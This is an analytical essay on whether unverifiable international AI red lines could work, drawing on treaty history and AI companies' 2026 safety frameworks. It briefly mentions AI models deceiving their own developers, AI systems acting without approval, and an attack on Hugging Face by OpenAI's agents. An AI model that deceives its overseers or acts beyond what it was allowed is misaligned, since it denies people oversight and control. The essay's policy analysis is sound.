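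If biological weapons had little military use, that would explain much of the compliance even if the treaty had no effect. Nixon's policy review supports this view, and so do the Soviet officers who wanted to close their own program. But *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes it. According to the review, secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a mass scale, and Washington then played down their value because it did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons.

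If the reviewer is right, the treaty's effect on countries without nuclear weapons matters most, because they had the most to gain from a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Their record is mixed. Iraq had signed but not ratified the treaty when it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. South Africa was a full member when it ran a small secret program in the 1980s. Dozens of other countries had competent microbiologists and apparently made no biological weapons. Many of them wouldn't have made any even without the treaty, and nobody can say how many changed their plans because of it.

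The treaty's clearest benefit came after Pasechnik defected. Because the Soviet Union had made a legal promise, Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow end the program, and Yeltsin had a standard by which to condemn it. Without the treaty, Pasechnik would have revealed an alarming program that broke no agreement on possessing such weapons. The demand only partly worked. The military institutes stayed closed to outsiders, but much of Biopreparat stopped its weapons work. Economic collapse and Russia's need for Western help probably contributed more to that than the treaty did.

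### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biological treaty and an AI red line on weapons are most alike in that both face the problem of dual use. Article I prohibits agents and toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, rather than listing forbidden organisms, so it covered genetically engineered pathogens that did not exist when diplomats wrote it. A red line defined by purpose could also apply to AI systems that nobody has built yet. But an inspector then has to judge intentions, and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk shows how hard that is even when the dangerous material has been found.

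Officials could also misread American intentions again. Soviet officials suspected that the United States had moved its weapons program into companies and universities, though little such work was going on there. The most capable American AI models are in companies, some of which work with the Pentagon, so a Chinese official who suspected a hidden military program would have a more plausible case than Smirnov had.

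The United States had given up biological weapons before it signed the treaty, so the treaty is a much poorer guide to red lines on conduct that governments still value, such as cyberattacks. It is even less useful for judging red lines on models that deceive their own developers, since the Soviet government at least knew that it was breaking the ban.

A larger difference is that an AI ban could itself be expensive for companies. No company sold biological weapons, and the treaty let drug makers keep all their products. They objected thirty years later, when the protocol would have let inspectors into their plants. The biological knowledge that makes an AI model useful to a drug company may also help someone make a weapon, and a developer that removes too much of it loses customers. Safeguards meant to refuse only dangerous requests reduce this cost, but developers still have to pay for them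 and lose some legitimate business when the safeguards refuse too much. Governments would therefore face pressure from AI companies to weaken a red line, whereas no industry had a similar stake when governments negotiated the biological treaty.

The main biological weapons programs belonged to states, which could order them closed, as Nixon did. Private companies build the leading AI models, and they compete with one another and with foreign rivals. Their employees can change jobs and talk to reporters, so a large secret program would be harder to hide than Biopreparat, at least in the United States. But a government that wanted to cheat would have less to hide than Moscow did, because it could adapt a commercial model instead of building a supposedly civilian organization to disguise the work.

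## What other unverified promises have done to conduct

Human rights treaties are better evidence of how unverified promises usually work than a single treaty with one very large violation, because researchers can compare well over a hundred governments across several decades. Expert committees read governments' reports on themselves, but they usually cannot enter a prison without the government's consent. Other states also have little reason to punish violations, since a government that tortures its own citizens seldom harms anyone abroad. They would have more reason to punish violations of an AI red line, because a rival's weapon would threaten other countries.

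### Treaties against torture and repression

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But once she controlled for factors such as economic development, war and democracy, she found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practice and several that seemed to be associated with worse. The records of full democracies, however, did tend to be better after ratification. In an essay for general readers, Hathaway wrote that the average torture record of countries in the convention against torture was almost indistinguishable from that of countries outside it.

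Her explanation is that ratifying a treaty both binds a government and announces its position. If nobody checks whether the government complies, it can take credit for the announcement and use it to deflect pressure for more difficult changes. Critics of AI red lines fear much the same false assurance. Hathaway adds that her results don't prove that treaties make governments worse. Abusive governments may be more inclined to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about violations in countries that have ratified.

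Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and found that ratifying human rights treaties was associated with more repression, while citizens' membership in international non-governmental organizations was associated with less. They rated each state's use of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale, mostly from the US State Department's annual reports. They then used ordered probit, a form of regression for ranked outcomes, and controlled for past repression, wealth, trade, democracy and population. For an average autocracy whose citizens belonged to no such organizations, the model predicted a 32% chance of widespread repression if the state had ratified none of the six main treaties and 46% if it had ratified all six. For an autocracy with many such memberships, the figures were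 24% and 37%.

The result about treaties is fragile. Ratifications and reported repression both rose over the period, so they could look connected even if they were unrelated. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for conditions that affected all countries in a given year, the estimated effect of ratification fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. They also could not tell whether ratification had encouraged repression or the governments were already becoming more repressive. The result about campaigners held up under the same test, but a government that lets its citizens join foreign organizations is probably less repressive to begin with.

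The human rights reports may have biased both studies' results. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors had become stricter, looking harder for abuses and counting more acts as abuse. When he corrected for this, ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better treatment of prisoners and opponents. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked the reports on a sample of 15 states and found that they did not systematically get longer or more detailed after ratification, but this does not rule out monitors becoming stricter with every country at once. A government that counted AI incidents before and after a red line would face the same difficulty, since testers are getting better at finding them.

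*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) is the most optimistic of the major studies. Simmons used cross-country statistics and case studies from Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia, and found that ratification improved practice on average. She attributes this to people inside the country. A treaty can force a subject onto the national agenda, give lawyers an argument in court, and encourage groups to organize because they have a promise to point to. In Israel, for example, a small rights group used the convention against torture to argue before the Supreme Court that interrogators could not apply "moderate physical pressure".

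The gains were largest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Simmons reasons that people in a stable autocracy have cause to protest but little chance of success, while people in a stable democracy already have most of the rights a treaty would give them. She therefore expects treaties to matter least in countries like the United States and China. Her reasoning applies less well to the United States for AI, because Americans do not already have most of what a red line would give them. But she also expects a treaty to do less when it threatens a government's central goals, and both governments treat leadership in AI as a central goal.

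Simmons (2012) later wrote, in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, that no single indicator, estimate or story proves the case, though she found the combination "pretty compelling". In a later experiment testing part of the argument, she asked Americans and Colombians whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if that made it harder to gather intelligence. Half were also told that a treaty their country had ratified outlawed such abuse. This raised the share answering yes from 56% to 67% among the Americans and from 37% to 50% among the Colombians. The respondents were mainly students and academics, and saying yes on a questionnaire didn't commit them to anything, but the random assignment makes it fairly clear that mentioning the treaty changed some answers.

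Simmons and Richard Nielsen also looked for evidence that governments are rewarded for empty promises. They found virtually no sign that ratifying the main treaties on torture and civil rights brought more aid, trade or investment. In 3,625 daily press briefings, the State Department ignored ratifications altogether. These findings count against the view that governments sign to gain credit abroad. They also suggest that other governments are harder to impress than critics of unverified bans assume, though a foreign ministry may well pay more attention to a rival's promise about weapons.

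### What signatories would have done anyway

These studies share a problem that George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom described in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). Governments choose which treaties to join, and they prefer those that require what they already meant to do. High compliance may therefore show only that a treaty requires little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves governments from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a government gains by cheating, and the heavier the punishment needed to prevent it.

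The difference in conduct between states inside and outside a treaty has two parts:

observed difference = effect of the treaty on its members + difference that would have existed anyway.

Comparing states that sign a treaty with states that refuse can overstate or understate the treaty's effect. Suppose 10% of the signatories would have violated the rule without the treaty, compared with 40% of the states that refuse. If signing lowers the first figure to 8%, a researcher will see a gap of 32 percentage points, of which the treaty caused two. But if abusive governments sign for cover, 50% of signatories might have violated the rule without the treaty. A treaty that lowered this to 45% would still look harmful, because the rate among non-signatories is 40%.

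Economists and political scientists have argued for years about whether Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement changes what countries do. It commits members not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, and outsiders can easily see whether they comply. Simmons found in 2000 that countries which accepted the obligation were much less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the obligation itself had little effect once she modeled the decision to accept it, including causes that nobody had measured. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had looked alike beforehand and found an effect after all. If specialists can't agree on the effect of a promise when anyone can see whether it is kept, they have little hope of measuring the effect when compliance is hidden.

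Simmons accepts that governments already inclined to comply are more likely to join a treaty, but points out that this screening works badly. Some governments that approve of a treaty stay out because their constitutions make ratification difficult, and some with no great interest in it join because their neighbors have. Researchers can therefore make a fair comparison between similar governments that did and did not join. Such pairs would be hard to find for frontier AI, because so few countries have companies that build it.

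Because of the selection problem, some AI red lines could also appear to work when they have no effect. Hardly any government wants a model that deceives its own developers, so a good record of compliance with a ban on such models would be almost no evidence that the ban had worked. A ban on offensive cyber systems would be much deeper in Downs and his colleagues' sense, and by their argument it would be the first to fail without enforcement.

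### Promises between enemies

Governments at war have a stronger motive to cheat than governments at peace, and the results of cheating are easier to see. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow rated how well each side in the interstate wars of the twentieth century kept the laws of war, including those on poison gas, the bombing of cities, and the treatment of prisoners and civilians. He then used regression to test whether a side's conduct depended on its enemy's conduct and on which treaties the two had ratified.

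Morrow found that armies tended to keep the rules when their enemies did, and that this reciprocity was stronger when both governments had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification was also associated with better conduct by democracies, but not by other governments. Armies complied better with the ban on chemical and biological weapons, whose use leaders can control, than with rules on prisoners and civilians, which any soldier can break.

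The main weakness in Morrow's account is that enemies in a war fight under many of the same conditions. If the fighting becomes desperate, both may start killing prisoners for that reason, and their conduct will look reciprocal even if neither is responding to the other. Histories of a war also often come from people defending one side. Still, Morrow's account fits what is known about poison gas in the Second World War, when both sides held stocks and feared retaliation.

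His results weaken the case for an unverifiable ban, because a government can't reciprocate conduct it doesn't see. The finding about control also weakens it, since leaders have less control over private developers, and over AI systems that act without approval, than over a stock of nerve gas.

### What 224 studies add up to

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to combine all the quantitative research on treaties. According to Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies. Steven Hoffman explains in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian matters, the environment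 and the sea had no measurable effect on average.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, in treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. They conclude that a new treaty outside these two areas is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

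This is the best statistical argument against an unverifiable red line, but it is also a problem for people who want a verified one, because inspections are a kind of oversight, and on these figures oversight alone has not helped. The finding makes sense if governments usually know about violations already and lack the will to respond, as happened with German rearmament between the wars. In that case, inspectors would matter mainly if someone punished the violations they found. The evidence isn't strong enough to establish this, because treaties with enforcement differ from others in many ways. For example, governments may accept sanctions only where they already expect to comply.

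A result that combines studies inherits their selection problem. The researchers also converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A small effect in a large sample can have the same Z as a large effect in a small one, so the scores measure statistical confidence more than benefit. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may not have been studied rigorously enough to show an effect.

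One of their results is a reason to read the others cautiously. The treaty with the most harmful apparent effects was the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labor. By 2001 it had 191 members, according to the table in Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, so almost no countries remained outside it for comparison. Some other change in those years is a more plausible explanation than a promise to protect children increasing child labor.

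The researchers also found larger effects when studies measured them from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves influence governments. This would strengthen the case for red lines, because diplomats can negotiate a ban whether or not anyone can verify it. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, and then the effect would be wrongly attributed to the signing. The same uncertainty applies to the hacking pledge of 2015.

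### What successful arms control had in common

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained states, even imperfectly or temporarily. They conclude that success depends on how much governments want a limit and how feasible it is to keep.

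In their account, governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or upsets the political order. Military value counts most. Whether a limit is feasible depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply and verify one another's compliance, and how many states must take part. The old limits on submarines and the bombing of cities failed partly because commanders found they could not follow them in practice. "No gas" and the ban on blinding lasers were easier to understand and keep.

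Scharre and Lamberth are more flexible about verification than most critics of red lines. They write that agreements need sufficient transparency, which national intelligence can sometimes supply without a formal verification system. They think a formal system may be necessary for weapons that a state can develop in secret, such as chemical or nuclear weapons. By that standard, a red line on AI models would seem to need one. Yet they count the ban on biological weapons, which never had a formal system, among the more successful agreements despite its violators. That fits Trager's view that governments need inspectors less when they don't much want the weapon.

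Their criteria also have a weakness, because it is easier to say a weapon has low military value after governments have given it up. As a rough guide, they still separate the proposed red lines fairly well. Deceiving developers has little military value, but the line against it is unclear and hard to comply with. The line on cyberattacks fails because cyberattacks are militarily valuable, whether or not compliance can be verified. The line on weapons of mass destruction is in between, because few armies want biological weapons but the wording is vague.

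The number of states is the one criterion that favors an agreement on AI. Very few countries can build the most capable models, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that agreements are easier when power is concentrated. The United States and the Soviet Union reached several during the Cold War despite their hostility. This advantage will shrink if more countries learn to build such models, or if capable ones become free to download.

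### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its own companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. It had no inspection system, though the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and answer each other's requests for help with investigations.

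The best-known measurement comes from FireEye, an American security company whose customers included many of the victims. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. The company saw more than 60 active intrusions by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Taken alone, this drop makes the promise look very successful, even though it had no inspectors.

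But FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, and Reuters reported that the steepest fall came in the summer before the two presidents met. The pledge cannot have caused these earlier falls, but the American pressure that led to the pledge might have. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama created a legal power to sanction foreign hackers, and by late August American newspapers were reporting that he might use it against Chinese companies. In September Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate.

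China also had its own reasons. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and bringing scattered hacking units under central control. His anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private customers. FireEye mentioned these reforms alongside the public exposure of Chinese hackers and the American threats, and did not give the pledge sole credit.

The fall may also have been smaller than FireEye's figures suggest, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. If the true number had stayed the same, its detection rate would have had to drop by more than five-sixths in about three years. The hackers did become harder to spot, but that would be a very large drop, so the number of intrusions probably did fall.

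In October 2015 another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had been trying to break into American technology and drug companies since the day after the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the campaign had reached more than 45 technology companies, and the American government called it a violation of the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges.

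The wording would have made some of these disputes hard to settle even with full access to the evidence. A stolen design for an aircraft engine can help both an air force and a commercial manufacturer, so whether the theft is a violation depends on why somebody stole it. An AI red line that applies only to malicious users has the same problem.

The pledge probably helped reduce commercial hacking for a year or two, or at least helped China's leaders confirm a reduction they had already begun. The reduction did not last, and the threat of sanctions may have done more than the promise, which fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding about enforcement. The pledge was also easier to monitor than most AI red lines would be, because the evidence was on the victims' own computers.

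False assurance does not seem to have been a serious problem here. American companies kept paying for security, investigators kept tracking Chinese groups, and prosecutors eventually cited the pledge publicly. Other governments found the pledge useful too, and the G20 countries, including China, endorsed the same principle in November 2015.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

The largest arms reductions ever made without inspection began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those for use in battle, from its ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

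Leaving out verification made this very fast. The two countries had spent nine years, with interruptions, negotiating the START treaty on long-range weapons. Bush's advisers put together the September plan in about three weeks, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) by Susan Koch, a former American official. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union was falling apart after the failed coup of August 1991, and thousands of its smaller warheads were in republics that were about to become independent.

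By May 1992 Russia said it had brought all the tactical warheads home from the other republics, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. Outsiders could partly check the withdrawals, since governments such as Ukraine's and Germany's had some idea of what was leaving their territory. But outsiders could not check whether Russia destroyed the warheads it had promised to destroy.

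Nobody outside Moscow knew how many tactical nuclear warheads the Soviet Union had in 1991. Estimates ran from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. Russian officials later said that they had cut the arsenal by three-quarters. Even if that is true, anywhere from 3,000 to about 5,500 warheads could have been left. An exchange of starting figures would have narrowed this range a good deal without any inspections.

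In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the measures were goodwill gestures, not obligations. Both statements could be true, because the two governments had chosen to make announcements instead of signing a treaty. Similar American complaints continued for years.

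Even so, these promises coincided with a large change in conduct. American estimates in recent years have put Russia's tactical arsenal at between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads, a small fraction of the Soviet one. Part of the decline would have happened anyway, because Russia could not easily pay for the regular maintenance that old warheads needed, and artillery shells meant for a battle in Germany had lost their purpose. The American army and navy no longer much wanted their tactical weapons either, so the selection problem applies to both governments. The exchange still probably helped Gorbachev overrule his generals, since he could show them that the Americans were giving up the same weapons.

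Critics can point out that Russia still has more tactical warheads than the United States, which has kept only about 200. Some American strategists see this imbalance as a result of one-sided restraint. But the United States had few plans for the weapons it destroyed, and it could have built new ones if it had wanted to match Russia.

The withdrawals are a poor model for most AI red lines because they were one-time actions. A government could announce that it had finished, and others could check whether the bunkers were empty. A red line requires a government to refrain from something indefinitely, and a new official or a new model can quickly undo years of compliance. A closer parallel would be a joint promise to retire particular AI systems by a certain date, with each side declaring beforehand which systems it had.

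### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies already have red lines of a kind. In a safety framework, a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and promises to take certain steps if a model reaches them. Unlike a government under a treaty, the company writes the rule, tests its own model, decides whether the result crosses the line, and can rewrite the rule afterwards. In 2026 two leading companies came up against their own lines.

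OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called "Critical" for the most dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model would reach it in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model at the next level down, "High", needed adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needed them during development, and OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

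On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it to selected organizations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers would get its full abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

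None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise. The 2025 framework allowed development to continue once the company had specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI may have done that before continuing. Axios had also reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules, so different rules may have applied by September. OpenAI has most of the information an outsider would need to judge compliance: which standard it adopted and when, what evidence showed that the safeguards met that standard, and what work on Astra continued in the meantime.

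The pauses are some evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI was also dealing with its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, which would have been a reason to stop training under any rules. The delay was also short, with 27 days between the first warning about the Critical level and the start of the release. That result is surprising if "halt" meant that OpenAI would not release such a model, but it may be what the framework intended if "halt" meant that OpenAI would install better safeguards first.

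OpenAI also deserves some credit for announcing that its own model was Critical. A company that only wanted to avoid trouble could have interpreted its tests generously and called the model High. But OpenAI was also telling customers and investors that Astra was extraordinarily capable, so the announcement did it less harm than a confession normally would.

Anthropic changed its promise before any dispute over whether the company had broken it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explained that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on published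 safety roadmaps and risk reports.

With this change, Anthropic is acting like a government that complies only while it thinks its rival probably complies too. If Anthropic stopped alone, a competitor with weaker safeguards might take the lead, and the pause could leave everyone less safe. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise without this condition. The original pledge was valuable to outsiders largely because it didn't depend on what other companies did. Under the new one, Anthropic judges both whether its safeguards are adequate and whether its lead is significant.

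In the same month, Anthropic refused to give up its two red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons and lost the federal government's business. It therefore kept one kind of promise while loosening another, and competition may explain why. A company can refuse a customer's request on its own, although rivals may take the contract. A pause in development achieves much less if rivals carry on.

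A red line agreed between governments would be harder to rewrite than a company's promise, but it would not solve the problem of judging compliance, because each government would still be the main judge of its own laboratories. Anthropic could change its policy by publishing a new version. A state in the Biological Weapons Convention cannot change the wording for everyone else, and if it wants to leave, it must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what extraordinary events have forced it to go.

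## Whether an unverified ban leads to a verified one or takes its place

Many defenders of unverified red lines see them as a first step. Governments would agree now on what to forbid and work out later how to check it. Many critics expect governments to stop at the first step, because leaders who have signed something feel less pressure to let inspectors in. People can disagree about this even if they agree that a signature proves little.

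During the nuclear test-ban talks of the 1950s and early 1960s, Western governments thought that an agreement without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent for later ones, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of interviews with diplomats. By then governments had already made an agreement on poison gas without such controls.

### From the Geneva Protocol to inspectors

An unverified ban on chemical weapons came 68 years before a verified one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. It had no inspectors, and many governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, bans chemical weapons altogether and has inspectors.

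The best evidence that the Protocol helped comes from the end of that period. Iraq, a party to the Protocol, used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. In January 1989, representatives of 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the Protocol and called for a complete ban as soon as possible. Because they already had a shared rule against using gas, they could concentrate on getting rid of it. But other changes probably mattered more. The Soviet Union had dropped its opposition to inspections on demand in 1987, and both superpowers had large stocks of aging chemical weapons that they no longer much wanted.

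There is little sign that the Protocol made governments complacent. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–33, they discussed banning preparations for chemical warfare, but the whole conference failed after Germany walked out. Later, the Biological Weapons Convention committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and they finished those negotiations 21 years after countries began signing the convention.

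But the Protocol covered biological as well as chemical weapons, and the later treaty on biological weapons still has no inspectors, since the attempt to add them collapsed in 2001. Because the same unverified ban preceded both treaties, it can't explain why only the chemical one is verified.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban is a better example for the critics. Scientists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on all tests seemed to require visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that experts from East and West concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing while they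 negotiated, without any agreed verification. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961.

The negotiators spent much of their time on the number of inspections. In August 1960, according to a chronology in Time, Moscow offered three a year in answer to an American suggestion of 20. It withdrew the offer in 1961. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, and Moscow was again offering two or three. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides had agreed on how inspectors would work. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks points out that three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither number came from a technical expert.

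The American figure of 20 inspections came from a plan to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. As a rough calculation, suppose that five of the 100 were secret tests and that inspectors picked their sites at random. The chance of visiting at least one test would have been about 14% with three inspections, 31% with seven and 68% with 20. Inspectors with good intelligence would have done better. Still, going from three inspections to seven would have roughly doubled a cheater's risk of being caught, while leaving him more likely than not to escape.

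The U.S. Air Force had also overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor", Burr and Montford report, and its work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake. With only 50 unidentified tremors, three inspections would have found one of the five tests about 28% of the time, nearly as often as seven inspections among 100 tremors. An error by a factor of two could therefore explain most of the gap between the two governments.

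In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ruled out even one inspection because he thought it would help spies, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. Negotiators then took only ten days to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In May, 34 US senators had already proposed a resolution for a partial ban, according to an IAEA history.

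The 1963 test ban treaty covered only tests that the negotiators could check, such as atmospheric tests, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, so it is not an example of an unverified ban. The equivalent of an AI red line would have been a promise not to test underground, with no inspectors, which the American government refused to make. The case is still useful because it shows what can happen to the part left out of an agreement after governments sign the rest.

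### How long the gap lasted

Governments tested underground for three more decades. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither ratified the agreement for years, but in 1976 each announced that it would keep to the limit, according to FAS, an association of American scientists. FAS dates talks on better verification to November 1987, and the new rules took effect in December 1990. Governments signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but it has not entered into force, according to NTI. Counting from 1963, it therefore took 27 years to get a verified limit on underground tests and 33 to get signatures on a full ban.

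From 1976 to 1990, the 150-kiloton limit was close to an unverified promise, since neither side could measure the other's explosions accurately. It produced the kind of dispute that critics of AI red lines predict. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit and blamed the lack of verification. Much of the disagreement was about geology, because seismic waves travel differently through the rock under the Soviet test site than through the rock under Nevada. A formula based on American tests could therefore overestimate the size of Soviet explosions. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

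Scientists from the two governments then ran joint experiments to compare ways of measuring an explosion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with making ratification possible. In this case, an unverified limit did lead to a verified one, after 14 years. As with chemical weapons, the breakthrough came as the Cold War was ending, so it is hard to know how much the earlier promise contributed.

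### Whether the 1963 treaty relieved the pressure

Kimball and Boese argue that the 1963 treaty unexpectedly reduced public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. People had been afraid of fallout, and in 1959 radioactive strontium began to show up in American wheat and milk. Moving tests underground ended most of the fallout.

Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, documented how quickly the public lost interest. In 1959, 64% of Americans called war, especially nuclear war, the country's most urgent problem. By 1965, only 16% did. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to earlier conventions, but it disbanded after 25 came to the one in spring 1964.

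The timing suggests that the treaty had an effect, but the two polls were six years apart and other things changed in between. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attributed the new mood partly to the end of the Cuban crisis and to better relations with Moscow. The Vietnam War soon gave protesters another cause. The treaty probably reduced public pressure somewhat, but the polls can't show by how much.

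Kennedy's bargain with the Joint Chiefs of Staff is firmer evidence for the critics. To get their support for the treaty, he promised them an aggressive program of underground tests, which the treaty did not ban, and more money for the weapons laboratories. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine. Anyone judging an AI red line should therefore ask what the military and the AI companies received in return for accepting it.

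Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, is more hopeful. He argues in PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* that the treaty proved nuclear arms control was feasible and that many other treaties followed. He may be right, but some of those treaties had other causes, such as the cost of the arms race. Khrushchev was refusing all inspections in July 1963, so the alternative to a partial treaty that summer was probably no treaty. But a better one might have been possible a few years later if fear of fallout had kept up the pressure for it.

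An unverified ban can be worth having even if it delays a verified one. Suppose, for illustration, that a year with an unverified ban is worth 1, a year with a verified ban is worth 5, and a year with neither is worth nothing. If governments that sign nothing have a 4% chance each year of agreeing on a verified ban, they can expect about 13 verified years out of the next 30, worth 65. If signing an unverified ban lowers that annual chance to 3%, they are still better off, with a total of about 73. If it lowers the chance to 2%, the total is about 61, and they would have done better to wait. Critics therefore need to show that an unverified ban would delay a verified one substantially. If the unverified ban is worth less, a shorter delay is enough to make signing it a mistake.

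### How often governments accept inspectors

A verified agreement may be unlikely in any one year, with or without a red line. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, came out of a research sprint in April 2026. The researchers used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by form of oversight. Some agreements let inspectors confirm what states report, some rely on the reports alone, and some only let members raise concerns. Nearly 40% have no oversight at all. The researchers counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

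The exact numbers depend on how the researchers classified each treaty during their two-day sprint, and some of their choices are debatable. In 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty against nuclear weapons that requires them to accept international inspections, which seems to contradict the count of zero for the 2000s. The researchers also credit independent inspection for the SALT agreements of the 1970s, although the superpowers checked those with their own satellites. But the general decline is real, and a government that refuses any red line until it can have inspectors may wait decades.

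In *Trust but Quantify*, a second team at the sprint, Miars, Riley and colleagues, tried to measure how strong verification is in 31 agreements. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100 based on six factors. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2. Whether inspections happen automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life the treaty covers each have a weight of 1.5. The inspectors' independence and the treaty's provisions for satellites and other national means of observation count for less. Users can change the weights in an online tool and see how the ranking shifts.

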